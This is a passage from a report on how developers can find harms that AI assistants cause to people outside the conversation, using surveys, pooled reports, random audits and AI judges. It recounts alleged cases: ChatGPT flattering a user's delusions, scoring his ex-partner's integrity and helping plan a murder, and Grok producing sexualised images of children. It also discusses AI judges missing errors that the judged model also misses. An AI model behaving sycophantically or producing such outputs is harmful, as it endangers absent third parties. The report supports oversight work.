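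| She withheld a report | Disguise individual answers | Apparently none on this subject; the methods come from survey research |

### Getting the agent to look

To answer a satisfaction question, the agent has to sum up months of use, and she probably best remembers the time she saved. A question about an event is narrower: "Did anything in an applicant's file contradict what the assistant wrote about him?" When Instagram surveyed users about specific bad experiences, it found far more of them than users' reports had shown.

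The possible answers should include "I didn't check", because an agent who never opened a file might otherwise tick "no". Suppose 60 of 100 agents say they didn't check, and four of the other 40 say they found a contradiction. The developer now knows that most of these rankings went out unchecked. It can't conclude that a tenth of all rankings are wrong, since the agents who checked may have done so because they already suspected something.

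The developer could also ask about the absent person, for example, "How would this applicant describe what the assistant wrote about him?" The agent can hardly answer that seriously without opening his file, so the developer should ask before the flat is let and show his bank statements beside the question. She might still skip it. In Exley and Kessler's experiments, fewer people avoided information when they had to say whether they wanted it before choosing an option. A product could likewise make the agent choose between "open file" and "continue without checking" before she sends a rejection, though she might soon click the second out of habit.

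Researchers who study user-led audits, in which ordinary users look for a system's faults, already ask users about harm to other people. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos et al., 2022), 22 people kept a diary of possible bias online for 14 days, explaining why each case might be harmful and whom it might harm. They sent 160 reports, 74 from everyday use and the rest from deliberate searching. One participant noticed that an image search for romantic couples had returned almost no older or same-sex couples. In a later workshop, a 46-year-old argued that such results harm elderly people, and recalled a young cousin insisting that grandmothers don't have boyfriends.

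So people can think about absent people when asked. But every participant answered the same questions, so we can't tell from the study whether naming the harmed person produced more or better reports. Participants also had little to lose by criticising a search engine.

*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for testing an image generator that includes a similar question. Users explain why an output could be harmful "and to whom", and describe what a fixed version would look like. One of the 45 students in a study found the "to whom" question vague because the answer depended on how someone would use the picture. This should be less of a problem for the agent, whose ranking has one obvious use and a named applicant at the bottom.

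The tool also let the students compare outputs, and 74% of their 164 reports involved comparisons between different prompts. One student had thought the pictures of "Pakistani people" were fine until they saw them beside much better ones of "Indian people". The study had no group without the comparison feature, so its effect is uncertain. For the agent, a developer could show the decorator's ranking next to that of an invented applicant who had payslips and the same income. If the invented applicant came near the top, the mistake would be easy to notice.

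Noticing a problem may not lead anyone to act on it. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a field study in which a browser tool warned 45 frequent chatbot users for two weeks about risks such as flattery and invented facts. Nearly all said they had become more aware of possible harms, but this did not necessarily change their behaviour in a discernible way. The warnings concerned risks to the users themselves. An agent who learns that her assistant misread a stranger's file has even less personal reason to act.

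### Who finds which harms

Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) argue in *End-User Audits* that experts can test only for problems they think of, while users see a system's effects in places auditors never visit. They built a tool that let people without technical training audit Perspective API, a widely used program that scores how toxic text is. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, the audits found the problems experts already knew about and some new ones.

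What people regard as harmful depends partly on who they are. For *Investigating What Factors Influence Users' Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination* (2024), Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues showed 2,179 Americans image-search results that earlier research had identified as biased. The table gives the percentage who called the results at least somewhat harmful, first among members of a marginalised group and then among everyone else.

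| Search and what it showed | Gender | Sexual orientation | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Professor style" or "doctor": only men | 69 / 45 | 67 / 57 | 55 / 62 |
| "Weddings" or "romantic couples": only heterosexual couples | 42 / 24 | 47 / 28 | 28 / 35 |
| "Babies" or "CEO": only white people | 75 / 56 | 76 / 62 | 63 / 66 |

People from marginalised genders and sexual orientations rated all three kinds of results more harshly, including those that did not concern their own group. People from marginalised races did not, even when the results showed only white people. Kingsley and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that publicity about discrimination may have made everyone more alert to racial bias.

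Participants with friends or relatives of a marginalised gender or orientation also had about 28% to 40% higher odds of giving a harsher rating. If this carries over to renting, a developer might learn more about the decorator's problem from agents with a self-employed brother or sister. The researchers recommend recruiting such allies so that the work does not all fall on the people the system harms.

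However, the participants were judging bias that researchers had already found. In 47 of 108 sampled explanations, people who saw no harm treated the search as purely technical and reasoned that it worked because it had returned relevant pictures. The agent could likewise conclude that a ranking works because it puts reliable tenants at the top.

To find out whether members of a group are also better at uncovering bias against it, researchers need members and outsiders to search separately. *STAR* (2024) describes a design in which members of a demographic group make half the attempts to provoke harmful responses about that group, and outsiders make the other half.

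Experience of prejudice can help people find subtle bias, but the search can be unpleasant. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked 20 people from regional South Korean universities, a group many employers look down on, to get chatbots to express that prejudice. Participants drew on discrimination they had experienced to decide what to try. The sessions caused them stress and negative thoughts about their own group, although they valued the chance to protect others. The researchers had screened out seven volunteers who showed signs of trauma, so an open call to users might cause more distress.

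### Before the benefit, or about somebody else

If an agent discounts harm to others, the developer needs to question her before she knows which answer suits her. For example, the developer could ask what she accepts as proof of income before the assistant ranks any applicants. If she accepts bank statements, the product could later warn her when a ranking breaks her own rule.

The evidence for asking users early is indirect. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, workers' views of an algorithm's fairness depended heavily on whether they had passed its test, but they all gave those views after learning the result. Nobody seems to have tested whether asking earlier makes users report more harm to others. An agent who has used the assistant for a year can no longer be asked early, but she could judge rankings made for another agency, which don't benefit her.

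Another approach is to ask users what has happened to other users. An agent may be willing to describe a colleague's bad ranking but not her own, because describing her own would mean admitting that she had sent an unfair rejection. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) includes a questionnaire for second-hand accounts, in which respondents state their relationship to the affected person and describe how that person's behaviour or emotions changed after connecting with the AI. They can answer without deciding whether the chatbot was to blame.

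Second-hand answers are better for discovering kinds of harm than for counting cases, because five colleagues may all describe the same case. People may also fill gaps in their knowledge with assumptions.

Asking people to judge harm to strangers has a similar weakness. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026), an AI model played characters of different races, genders and political views making everyday decisions. The researchers found decisions on which the groups differed, showed 306 of them in pairs to 500 Americans, and asked which decision in each pair more urgently needed a review for bias.

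Participants often dismissed a difference because it seemed realistic. In one scenario, every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. Participants ranked this case 276th, and one wrote that it "actually seems believable". In another scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women look frightened, while another thought it was what a woman would do. When different people compared the same two cases, they chose the same one only 52.9% of the time, barely more often than chance.

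Letting agents who believe self-employed tenants are risky may likewise find the decorator's low ranking realistic. Alexander and colleagues suggest asking people whether they would want an AI agent to make decisions for them on the basis of their race. A letting agent could similarly be asked whether she would accept being turned down for a flat because of how she earns her living. The researchers have not tested whether such questions change people's answers.

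### Redesigned forms at Facebook and eBay

Some users give up because the form doesn't fit what happened. Béjar told the Senate subcommittee that when Facebook's reporting form covered only bullying and harassment, 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds completed it. After his team redesigned it, 82% did, although the later version had more steps and covered more problems. Teenagers said what was happening, what emotion they felt and how strong it was, in language the team had developed with other teenagers. Facebook then offered help based on their answers.

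The increase is large, but the comparison wasn't controlled. The new form covered different problems, so different teenagers may have used it. The figures also seem to cover only teenagers who had started the form. If 1,000 teenagers opened each version, completed forms would rise from 110 to 820, but the percentages don't show how many more teenagers began to report.

More importantly, these teenagers were reporting their own distress and got help in return. The agent has no distress to report, and any help would go to the decorator. Béjar thought the best way to measure success was to ask users whether they got help with what they needed, but the agent could answer yes while the decorator was still looking for a flat.

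His advice about wording applies more directly. He says platforms often make people misdescribe an experience to fit a category taken from company policy. An agent who would never call a ranking "harmful content" might readily tick "It got something wrong about an applicant". She should also be able to attach the file, because a reviewer who saw only "income not verified" would probably see nothing wrong. Béjar's team found that in half of the cases teenagers considered most intense, the content looked harmless to outsiders.

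The eBay study by Frik and colleagues found similar problems with categories in forms for generative AI. Several of the buyers and sellers who tested the prototype took "unsafe" to mean physically dangerous, and some couldn't see how "stereotyping or bias" applied to eBay. The researchers recommend replacing three confusing options with two, "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful". Neither label indicates who suffered the harm. A developer could add the question "Who did this affect?", with the options "me" and "someone else".

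Frik and colleagues warn that labels such as "Helpful" and "Not helpful" can make users think about the output's value to themselves. But they also recommend telling users how their feedback will benefit them, for example through better recommendations. That may well bring in more comments, but it could distract the agent from the decorator. When asking about applicants, the developer might do better to explain how an answer could help applicants.

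They suggest keeping thumbs up and down as the main way to give feedback and adding a separate "Report a problem" option for more serious matters. This might also make it easier for grateful users to report harm. The agent could give the assistant a thumbs-up for saving her an afternoon, then report what it did to the decorator without feeling that the report cancelled her thanks. But the participants were imagining problems with features such as a shopping assistant, so the study can't show whether satisfied users would report harm to someone else. eBay plans to base a new feedback survey on the prototype, which would be a good chance to find out.

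Simply asking people to report harm may matter as much as the form. In League of Legends, opponents reported misconduct much more often when someone had apparently asked them to.

### Making a report safe

An agent who depends on her assistant may worry that enough complaints will lead the developer to withdraw it. Anonymity doesn't remove that worry, because she would lose the assistant along with everyone else. The developer could promise not to suspend her account because of a report, and to give her notice and a replacement if it has to remove a feature. It can't honestly promise that nothing will change, because reports are meant to lead to changes. No study in this report has tested such a promise on AI users.

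Anonymity helps more with other fears, such as her employer asking why she sent the rejection. Most of the eBay participants were not very worried about giving their names, and some wanted the company to be able to contact them. A few doubted that an option to hide their identity would work. The participants had little to fear from eBay, so people who use an assistant at work might feel differently.

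Users also learn from how a company treats earlier reports. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, describes a few who tried to report harm and met with "deflection, blame, or silence". One had filed a formal complaint with OpenAI and was still waiting for an answer after more than a month. Another left the companion service Nomi.AI because its developers had become confrontational with people who raised problems. These users were complaining about their own experiences, and someone reporting harm to others would presumably have less at stake and give up sooner.

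### Disguising individual answers

A survey method called randomised response protects people without requiring them to trust the developer. Suppose the question is "In the past month, did you notice a mistake that hurt an applicant and decide not to report it?" Each agent privately rolls a die. If it lands on one, she must say yes, and if it lands on six, she must say no. On any other number she tells the truth. A "yes" therefore proves nothing about her, but the developer can still work out the share of agents who withheld a report:

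share who say yes = 1/6 + 4/6 × true share

If 20% say yes, the true share is (0.20 − 1/6) ÷ 4/6, or 5%. Among 3,000 agents, 600 would say yes, about 500 of them because they rolled a one. An agent who said yes would have only a 21% chance of having withheld a report.

The die makes the estimate less precise. With 3,000 agents, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 3,000) ÷ 4/6 ≈ 0.021

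The true share is therefore probably between 3% and 7%. If agents answered a direct question honestly, surveying about 400 of them would give the same precision. The method is worth the extra respondents only if many agents would lie when asked directly.

The method also fails if people ignore the die. An agent who hasn't hidden a mistake may not want to say she has, even when she rolls a one and is supposed to say yes. If a tenth of those who roll a one say no anyway, the share of yeses falls to 18.3% and the estimate drops from 5% to 2.5%. If a fifth do so, the estimate is zero. The die should be physical, because an agent can't tell whether the developer records rolls of an on-screen die.

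A list experiment doesn't need a die. The developer randomly divides agents into two groups. The first group gets four harmless statements, such as "I used the assistant on a weekend", and the second gets the same four plus one about withholding a report. Agents say how many of the statements are true of them, but not which ones. If the average is 2.10 in the first group and 2.15 in the second, the difference of 0.05 suggests that the extra statement is true of 5% of agents.

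This method is usually even less precise. With 1,500 agents in each group and a standard deviation of one in their answers, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the developer could not distinguish 5% from zero. The developer also has to choose the harmless statements carefully, because an agent who says that all five statements are true reveals her answer to the sensitive one.

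Researchers have used both methods to ask about drug use and other things people tend to hide, but apparently not to ask AI users about harm to others. The methods measure only what users knowingly keep quiet about, so an agent who never opened the decorator's file would truthfully answer no. The developer would also learn how common silence was, but not which applicants the assistant had misjudged.

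### How asking can go wrong

A leading question can produce false reports. Suppose the assistant wrongly marks down an applicant in 100 of 10,000 rankings. If the developer asks "Which applicant did the assistant treat unfairly?", agents might find 80 of those mistakes but also name an applicant in 5% of the 9,900 sound rankings. Only 80 of the resulting 575 reports, or 14%, would be correct. The developer could estimate the number of false reports by including some rankings it has already checked and found to be sound.

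Examples can also steer what people report. In the WeAudit study, students who looked at more examples of bias sent more reports for each prompt they tried (a correlation of 0.77), but their reports were often only small variations on the examples. One student saw an example about professional and unprofessional hairstyles, then submitted a report about professional and unprofessional headshots. Although the tool pointed out neglected topics, 69% of the tags for affected groups were about race or gender.

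Some people may report harm to seem conscientious or to earn a reward. One AI professional whom Deng and colleagues interviewed suggested paying bonuses for reports of neglected kinds of harm. This might broaden the search, but it would also give people a reason to pad their reports. Having other users check the reports only partly solves this problem. On average, about 80% of the checkers in the study understood why the reporter thought an output was harmful. But in a few cases the researchers understood a report that most checkers did not, possibly because few checkers belonged to the reporter's group. If a report is about an applicant's ranking, a developer can check it against the applicant's file instead of asking other users to judge it.

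Users who are asked too many questions will learn to dismiss them. If the developer asks about one ranking in every 200, chosen at random, an agent who requests 40 rankings a week will see one question every five weeks on average. A thousand such agents would still receive 200 questions a week. Random selection also stops the developer from hearing only about the rankings that agents found memorable.

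Reviewing an output is easier for users than inventing prompts that might expose a problem. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) identifies the burden of inventing harmful content as one limit on user audits. Another limit is that no fixed group could try everything someone might type into a generative system. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) adds that existing audits focus on harms that users find unpleasant. A satisfied user whose use of the system harms someone else has a pleasant experience.

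Even a careful and willing agent can't report a bias too small for her to notice. Suppose her assistant puts 60% of self-employed applicants in the bottom half of its rankings when only 50% belong there. If she sees 20 of them in a year, about 12 will be in the bottom half. A fair assistant would put at least 12 there about a quarter of the time by chance, so she would have no good reason to suspect anything. The bias would be unmistakable among 2,000 such applicants, but no single agent sees that many.

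## How to hear from affected people and find harm nobody reports

Even careful agents will miss some harm to applicants, so the developer also needs to hear from the people being ranked. The case against relying on users' approval rests on the assumption that people like them can seldom report what happened to them. But a lawsuit filed in San Francisco in April 2026 concerns a woman who did report what happened to her.

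### A warning about somebody else's account

The woman, who is suing OpenAI as Jane Doe, says ChatGPT fed her former partner's delusions and helped him harass her. Most of what follows comes from her lawyers' *Complaint* (Edelson PC, 2026) and is allegation, not established fact.

After months of heavy use of GPT-4o, the man became convinced that he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea. In July 2025, Doe urged him to see a mental health professional. He answered that ChatGPT had scored him "a level 10 in sanity", and added, "It did what no person did: it listened." He also had the model write dozens of psychological reports about her, based only on his side of the story. One gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. He sent reports like these to her family, friends and colleagues.

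On 28 August, OpenAI deactivated his account for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and OpenAI rejected the appeal the same day but restored the account the next day and apologised. Soon afterwards he sent its safety team a link to one of the reports about Doe. The reply dealt only with his trouble getting back into his paid subscription. Doe knew about these exchanges because he had blind-copied her on his emails.

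On 13 November, Doe wrote to OpenAI herself. She named the man, gave his email address, described the reports and asked for a permanent ban. A support agent replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that the company was reviewing it. She says she heard nothing more. The man went on to threaten her, and in January 2026 police arrested him on charges of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, then ordered his release in April because the state had taken too long to move him to a mental health facility.

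Doe sued the day after the release order. In Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), her lawyers asked the court to make OpenAI block the man, warn Doe if he tried to return, alert the police and other possible victims to any threat, and hand over his chat logs. OpenAI had agreed only to suspend his account and take steps against new ones. On 13 April, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Edelson PC's overview of AI lawsuits (2026), published on 27 May, describes the allegations but gives no outcome.

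According to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*, OpenAI told reporters it was investigating the claims and improving how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress. It also said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. That timing is hard to reconcile with the reply Doe says she received in November.

If her account is accurate, Doe could report the harm because the man had sent her the evidence. Her report then seems to have stalled at OpenAI. The company decided his appeal within hours and reversed that decision the next day, but she received only an acknowledgement of her notice. OpenAI may have reviewed the account and decided not to act, or may not have wanted to discuss his account with her. But her lawyers say he had unrestricted access until they intervened.

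The man would have looked like a satisfied user. He paid for the service, used it heavily and pleaded with the company when he lost his subscription. The reports that harmed Doe also appear to have been what he wanted.

### When relatives have to speak

Some people cannot report a harm because it killed them. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and then himself. Other people do not know they are in danger. Eight people died in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Affected families, represented by Edelson PC, allege that OpenAI's staff reviewed the killer's account eight months earlier and urged the company to tell the police, but that its leaders overruled them. OpenAI has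 acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman has apologised.

In that case, if the families are right, OpenAI found the threat without an outside report but did not pass on a warning. Whether the law required one is in dispute. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

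Lawsuits reveal only a few harms, most of them severe. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that, in July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers expected suits over harm linked to ChatGPT to rise from about two dozen to 50 or more. Many of these suits concern users who harmed themselves. Complaining to a regulator costs a relative much less than suing. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, accepts complaints from anyone, but it uses them to look for patterns rather than to resolve individual cases.

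### The pictures Grok made

Harm is easier to report when the output is public. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, to alter photographs of real people. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that a picture and a few words were enough to produce images of children undressed or in sexual positions. She puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

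The users who asked for these pictures got them and had no reason to complain. But the pictures appeared on X, where researchers, regulators and the people pictured could also see them.

X announced in January 2026 that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The European Commission opened an investigation, and an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced its existing ones.

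Women whom Grok had depicted in sexual situations also sued xAI. A federal judge let them stay anonymous because their fear of retaliation was reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. People in their position may therefore hesitate to report even a public picture, especially if the report reveals their name to the person who requested the picture.

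The Grok case is evidence that third parties can sometimes make themselves heard. There is less reason to expect this when the harm happens in a private conversation, since nobody on X could have come across the ranking that lost the decorator his flat.

### Who has a right to complain

Three laws give some rights to people who have never used the product:

| Law | Who may complain | Subject | What must happen next |
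|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 16 | Any person or organisation | Content on a hosting service that they consider illegal | The service decides what to do and tells them |
| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach | A breach of the AI Act | The national authority takes the complaint into account in its supervision |
| US Take It Down Act | The person shown, or someone acting for them | Intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones | The platform removes the image within 48 hours of a valid request |

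Article 85 has applied since 2 August 2026, and American platforms have had to run a removal process since May. Both are too recent to show much about how people use them.

These rights would have done little for Doe even if she had lived in Europe. Article 16 covers content that a hosting service stores for its users, such as posts on a social network, but the man sent the reports by email. An Article 85 complaint might have prompted an authority to look at ChatGPT, but the authority would not have had to settle her case. The American law is much faster, but it covers only intimate images.

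The decorator can't file an Article 16 notice, because it has to give the location of the illegal content and he doesn't know that any exists. To use Article 85, he would need grounds to suspect a breach, and he has only an email saying that the flat has gone to someone else. The AI Act will require organisations to tell people when certain high-risk systems help to make decisions about them. That duty does not apply yet, and the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include choosing tenants.

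If the rejection email told the applicant only that the agency used AI, he would still not know that the assistant had written "income not verified" about a file that contained his bank statements. A more useful email would quote the remark and invite him to correct it.

### Pooling reports that prove little alone

A rejected applicant can rarely tell from his own case whether he was treated unfairly, but many applicants' cases together might show it. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose collecting reports about a particular system over time, looking for patterns, and acting when one appears. They model the idea partly on the American system for reporting vaccine side effects, where an unusual number of reports about one vaccine prompts further research.

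Anyone the system affects may submit a report. In one example, an activist group invites everyone who has applied for a loan at a bank to report possible discrimination. The group then checks whether the bank turns down financially healthy Black applicants more often. Applicants can report without knowing how the bank's algorithm works, or even that it has one.

A tenants' union could do the same for letting agencies that use the assistant. With invented numbers, it would work like this:

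1. The union decides whom to count: applicants who could afford the flat. It finds that 15% of them are self-employed.
2. It asks rejected applicants to report decisions that seem wrong, and to say how they earn their living.
3. It receives 40 reports. If self-employed people were no more likely than others to report, about six would come from them (40 × 0.15).
4. In fact, 14 do. If each report had a 15% chance of coming from a self-employed person, 14 or more would occur only about 0.14% of the time, or once in 700.
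5. The union asks the developer to check the assistant's rankings of self-employed applicants.

Self-employed people reported at about three times the rate of everyone else, but the calculation doesn't show why. The assistant may have harmed them three times as often, or they may be quicker to suspect unfairness because other landlords have rejected them before.

The union can allow for some difference in readiness to report. Suppose it thinks self-employed people might be up to twice as ready as others to report the same treatment. Even if the assistant harmed everyone equally, their expected share of the reports would then be:

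(2 × 0.15) / (2 × 0.15 + 0.85) ≈ 26%

If their share were 26%, 14 or more of the 40 reports would come from them about 14% of the time. The union would need more reports to rule out that explanation, and 120 would probably be enough if the proportions stayed the same.

If the union looks often enough, it will also find patterns that arise by chance. If it tested 50 unrelated groups and treated any one-in-700 result as an alarm, it would have about a 7% chance of at least one false alarm. Checking after every new report raises the risk further, so the union should use a statistical test designed for repeated checks. It also needs a reliable source for the 15% figure. If self-employed people actually make up 30% of the applicants who can afford these flats, 14 reports out of 40 are unremarkable.

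Who runs the system also matters. Dai and colleagues say it could be the developer, an organisation that uses the product, or an outsider such as a charity or government body. The developer can look up what the assistant wrote, but has no contact with the decorator. The agency has his address, but would be inviting complaints about its own decisions. A tenants' union has neither the logs nor a list of applicants, though the decorator might trust it more than he trusts the agency.

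Dai and colleagues knew of no such system in mainstream use for AI. People already complain on social media, as they did about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but these complaints tend to be about problems that attract attention, and a post about one self-employed man's rejection is unlikely to spread far.

### Checking decisions at random

To find harm that nobody reports, the developer or agency can check a random sample of rankings. This doesn't rely on anyone's willingness to complain and, unlike capture–recapture, doesn't need two independent sources of reports.

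A reviewer would read each chosen applicant's file, decide whether it proves enough income, and only then see the assistant's remark and compare it with that decision. Reading the remark first could lead the reviewer to overlook the same bank statements the agent did. A second reviewer could check some of the files to see how often two careful people disagree.

If self-employed people make up 15% of applicants, a random sample of 500 will include only about 75 of them. The reviewers would learn more by checking 250 self-employed applicants and 250 others. Suppose they find that the assistant wrongly marked down 20 of the self-employed (8%) and three of the others (1.2%). The overall rate is not 23 out of 500, because the sample contains too many self-employed people. Each group has to count in proportion to its real size:

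0.15 × 8% + 0.85 × 1.2% ≈ 2.2%

The 95% confidence intervals run from about 5% to 12% for self-employed applicants and from 0.4% to 3.5% for the others. These intervals are far enough apart to show a problem, but too wide to measure it precisely. At ten minutes a file, the whole check would take about 83 hours.

Researchers outside the company can do this when outputs are public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reached the figure of 23,000 for Grok by classifying a sample of the images and scaling up, which didn't require complaints from children or their parents.

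Following up on later outcomes is hard because nobody can observe whether the decorator would have paid his rent, since he never moved in. The agent knows that the tenants she chose pay theirs, and she may take this as proof that the rankings work. But an assistant that rejected every self-employed applicant could have a perfect record by this measure, as long as the remaining applicants were reliable. The reviewers therefore need to judge the decision by what was in the decorator's file at the time.

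They could still follow up on the harm by asking a random sample of rejected applicants, three months later, whether they had found a home and how the delay had affected them. Some would turn out to have found a better flat. Comparing applicants whom the assistant misread with similar ones it read correctly would help separate the effect of the mistake from the general difficulty of renting.

### Asking the people affected

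A reviewer can notice that income is missing but may not know what else mattered to the applicant. The decorator could explain that a gap in his earnings was parental leave, or that he had lost two earlier flats after the same kind of remark.

An interviewer should first ask what happened and bring up AI later. Few of the California renters TechEquity surveyed could name a company that had screened them, so a question about "your experience with our AI" would puzzle most applicants. The interviewer could ask applicants when they applied, which documents they sent and what reason they received, then show them the assistant's remark and ask whether it was right.

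The agency would have to send the invitations, since the developer shouldn't collect applicants' addresses just to interview them. The agency should choose applicants at random and offer to pay for their time. Otherwise those who agreed to talk might be mostly the angriest, or those with the most free time. The agency might fear that an apology in an interview could become evidence in court.

Applicants have their own interests, just as agents do. A man who couldn't afford the flat may believe that the assistant treated him unfairly. His file can settle some of these disputes, but in a quarrel between partners there may be no file. The developer also cannot contact the absent partner without revealing that the user talked to an assistant about the relationship, which could put the user in danger.

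Even a few interviews can improve the other methods. If three applicants mention that the assistant treated irregular monthly income as missing income, reviewers can look for that mistake in hundreds of files and count how often it occurs, which the interviews alone would not show.

### An AI judge on the absent person's side

An AI model can read far more conversations than people can. Anthropic already uses a system called Clio to group Claude conversations by topic and find uses it had not anticipated. A developer could use something similar to find conversations in which the assistant assesses a particular person who isn't there. A second model would then read each one and answer questions such as what the absent person would say is untrue or missing, which lines in the conversation support that, and what the assistant encouraged the user to do.

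A judge could plausibly detect the remark about the decorator, because his bank statements are in the conversation. It could also detect that an assistant gave a former girlfriend 26% for integrity based only on her ex-partner's account. It would not have to decide which ex-partner was telling the truth.

That restraint matters because the judge usually has only one side of the story. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fuelled a woman's delusions that her husband was abusive, then helped her plan his murder. Another user might give the same description of a husband who really is abusive. A judge that automatically took the absent person's side would steer the developer towards making the assistant doubt that user. It should instead check whether the assistant treated an accusation as proven, and whether its advice would have been reasonable either way.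 Advice on finding a refuge would pass the second test, unlike a plan to kill someone.

However, AI judges often fail to recognise a corrected reply. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed a strong model pairs of replies from real conversations, where only one reply in each pair had fixed the user's problem. The model could choose either reply or call a tie. It chose the reply that fixed the problem 34% of the time when a large model had written both replies, and 54% of the time when a small model had written them.

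Those figures may exaggerate the judge's weakness. Another automated check was used to identify which reply contained the fix, and on real conversations it agreed with a human reviewer only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.24). On other replies, in which the researchers had planted errors, the check agreed well with human reviewers (0.81), and the judge chose correctly 55% of the time for the large model's replies and 81% for the small one's.

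Judges also seem to share the blind spots of the models that write the replies. As a judge, the large model was right 88% of the time on errors it could correct unaided, but 72% of the time on errors it could correct only after feedback. If an assistant doesn't recognise bank statements as proof of income, a judge built on the same model may not either.

All of these problems concerned the user rather than an absent person, and nobody had told the judge what to look for. The automated check did much better on planted errors when the researchers gave it a description of the error. So it may help to give the judge descriptions of specific mistakes that applicants and reviewers have found, rather than ask it to look for unfairness in general. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not test this on harm to others.

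Before trusting a judge, the developer should measure how often it is wrong. It could plant mistakes in some rankings, check other rankings by hand, and find the share of mistakes the judge catches and the share of sound rankings it wrongly flags. Then:

true share of mistakes = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the judge catches 60% of mistakes, wrongly flags 4% of sound rankings, and flags 5.2% of 100,000 rankings overall. The estimated share of mistakes is (5.2 − 4) / (60 − 4), or about 2.1%, close to what the random check found. But if the judge wrongly flags 5% of sound rankings, the estimate falls to 0.4%, and if it wrongly flags 3%, the estimate rises to 3.9%. So when a harm is rare, a small uncertainty in the judge's false-alarm rate can make the estimate badly wrong.

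The flags can still help find individual mistakes. About a quarter of the 5,200 flagged rankings would be wrong, compared with one in 50 in a random sample. The developer could use the random sample to measure the harm and the flags to find more examples of it.

### Privacy, false complaints and cost

Reading logs to protect third parties intrudes on users. Two ChatGPT users have brought a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about their privacy while "strangers" at other companies reviewed millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. If an AI judge screened conversations first, people would read far fewer of them, but many users may object to any reading. A developer should at least tell users that their conversations are read, remove names before reviewers see the text, and delete what it no longer needs.

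The decorator also has a claim to privacy. His bank statements reached the developer without his knowledge, and a review would show them to another stranger. He might welcome that if it got him a fair hearing, but nobody has asked him. For a small check, the agency's own staff could review the files and give the developer only the counts.

An affected person who reports a user also needs protection from that user. If OpenAI had banned Doe's former partner and told him she had asked for the ban, she might have been in greater danger. A developer can tell a user which rule he broke without revealing who complained. But if the complaint describes something only one person could know, even naming the rule may reveal who made it.

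The greater difficulty is that anybody can pretend to be a victim. The man in Doe's lawsuit told OpenAI that she had subjected him to "the greatest relational abuse" of his life. If OpenAI cut off users whenever an ex-partner complained, someone like him could have used the rule against her. She would have lost ChatGPT's help with whatever she used it for, perhaps including seeking a protective order.

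In many cases, the developer can check a complaint against its own records. Doe had described a scored report that ChatGPT wrote about her, and the developer could check whether it was in the man's account. If it was, the developer could stop the assistant from writing more reports about her while a person reviewed the rest, which would barely affect an innocent user. It could reserve a full ban for stronger evidence.

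Official documents help, but they can come too late. According to a summary quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Doe eventually obtained an emergency protective order, and there was a separate warrant for the man's arrest for electronic harassment and stalking. If the developer acted only on such documents, someone in her position might have to endure months of harassment first.

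Short deadlines make false complaints harder to catch. The Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to act on a complaint, which helps real victims but leaves little time to check a disputed picture. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must temporarily stop processing notices from people who often send plainly unfounded ones, after warning them. This deters repeated abuse, but a single false complaint may be enough for a vengeful ex-partner.

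Checking 500 randomly chosen files takes about two working weeks, while spending five minutes on each of the judge's 5,200 flags would take more than ten. Interviews cost more per person, and a channel for urgent complaints needs trained staff at all hours. A small company could begin with the random check, which would show whether there was enough harm to justify the other methods.

### Putting the findings to use

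This will help the next applicant only if the findings lead to changes in the assistant. Dai and colleagues make action part of their definition and suggest that whoever runs the system should link particular findings to particular responses. For instance, the developer might decide to withdraw an update if the error rate for self-employed applicants rises above a set limit, even if agents like the new version. Setting the limit beforehand makes it harder to explain away an awkward result.

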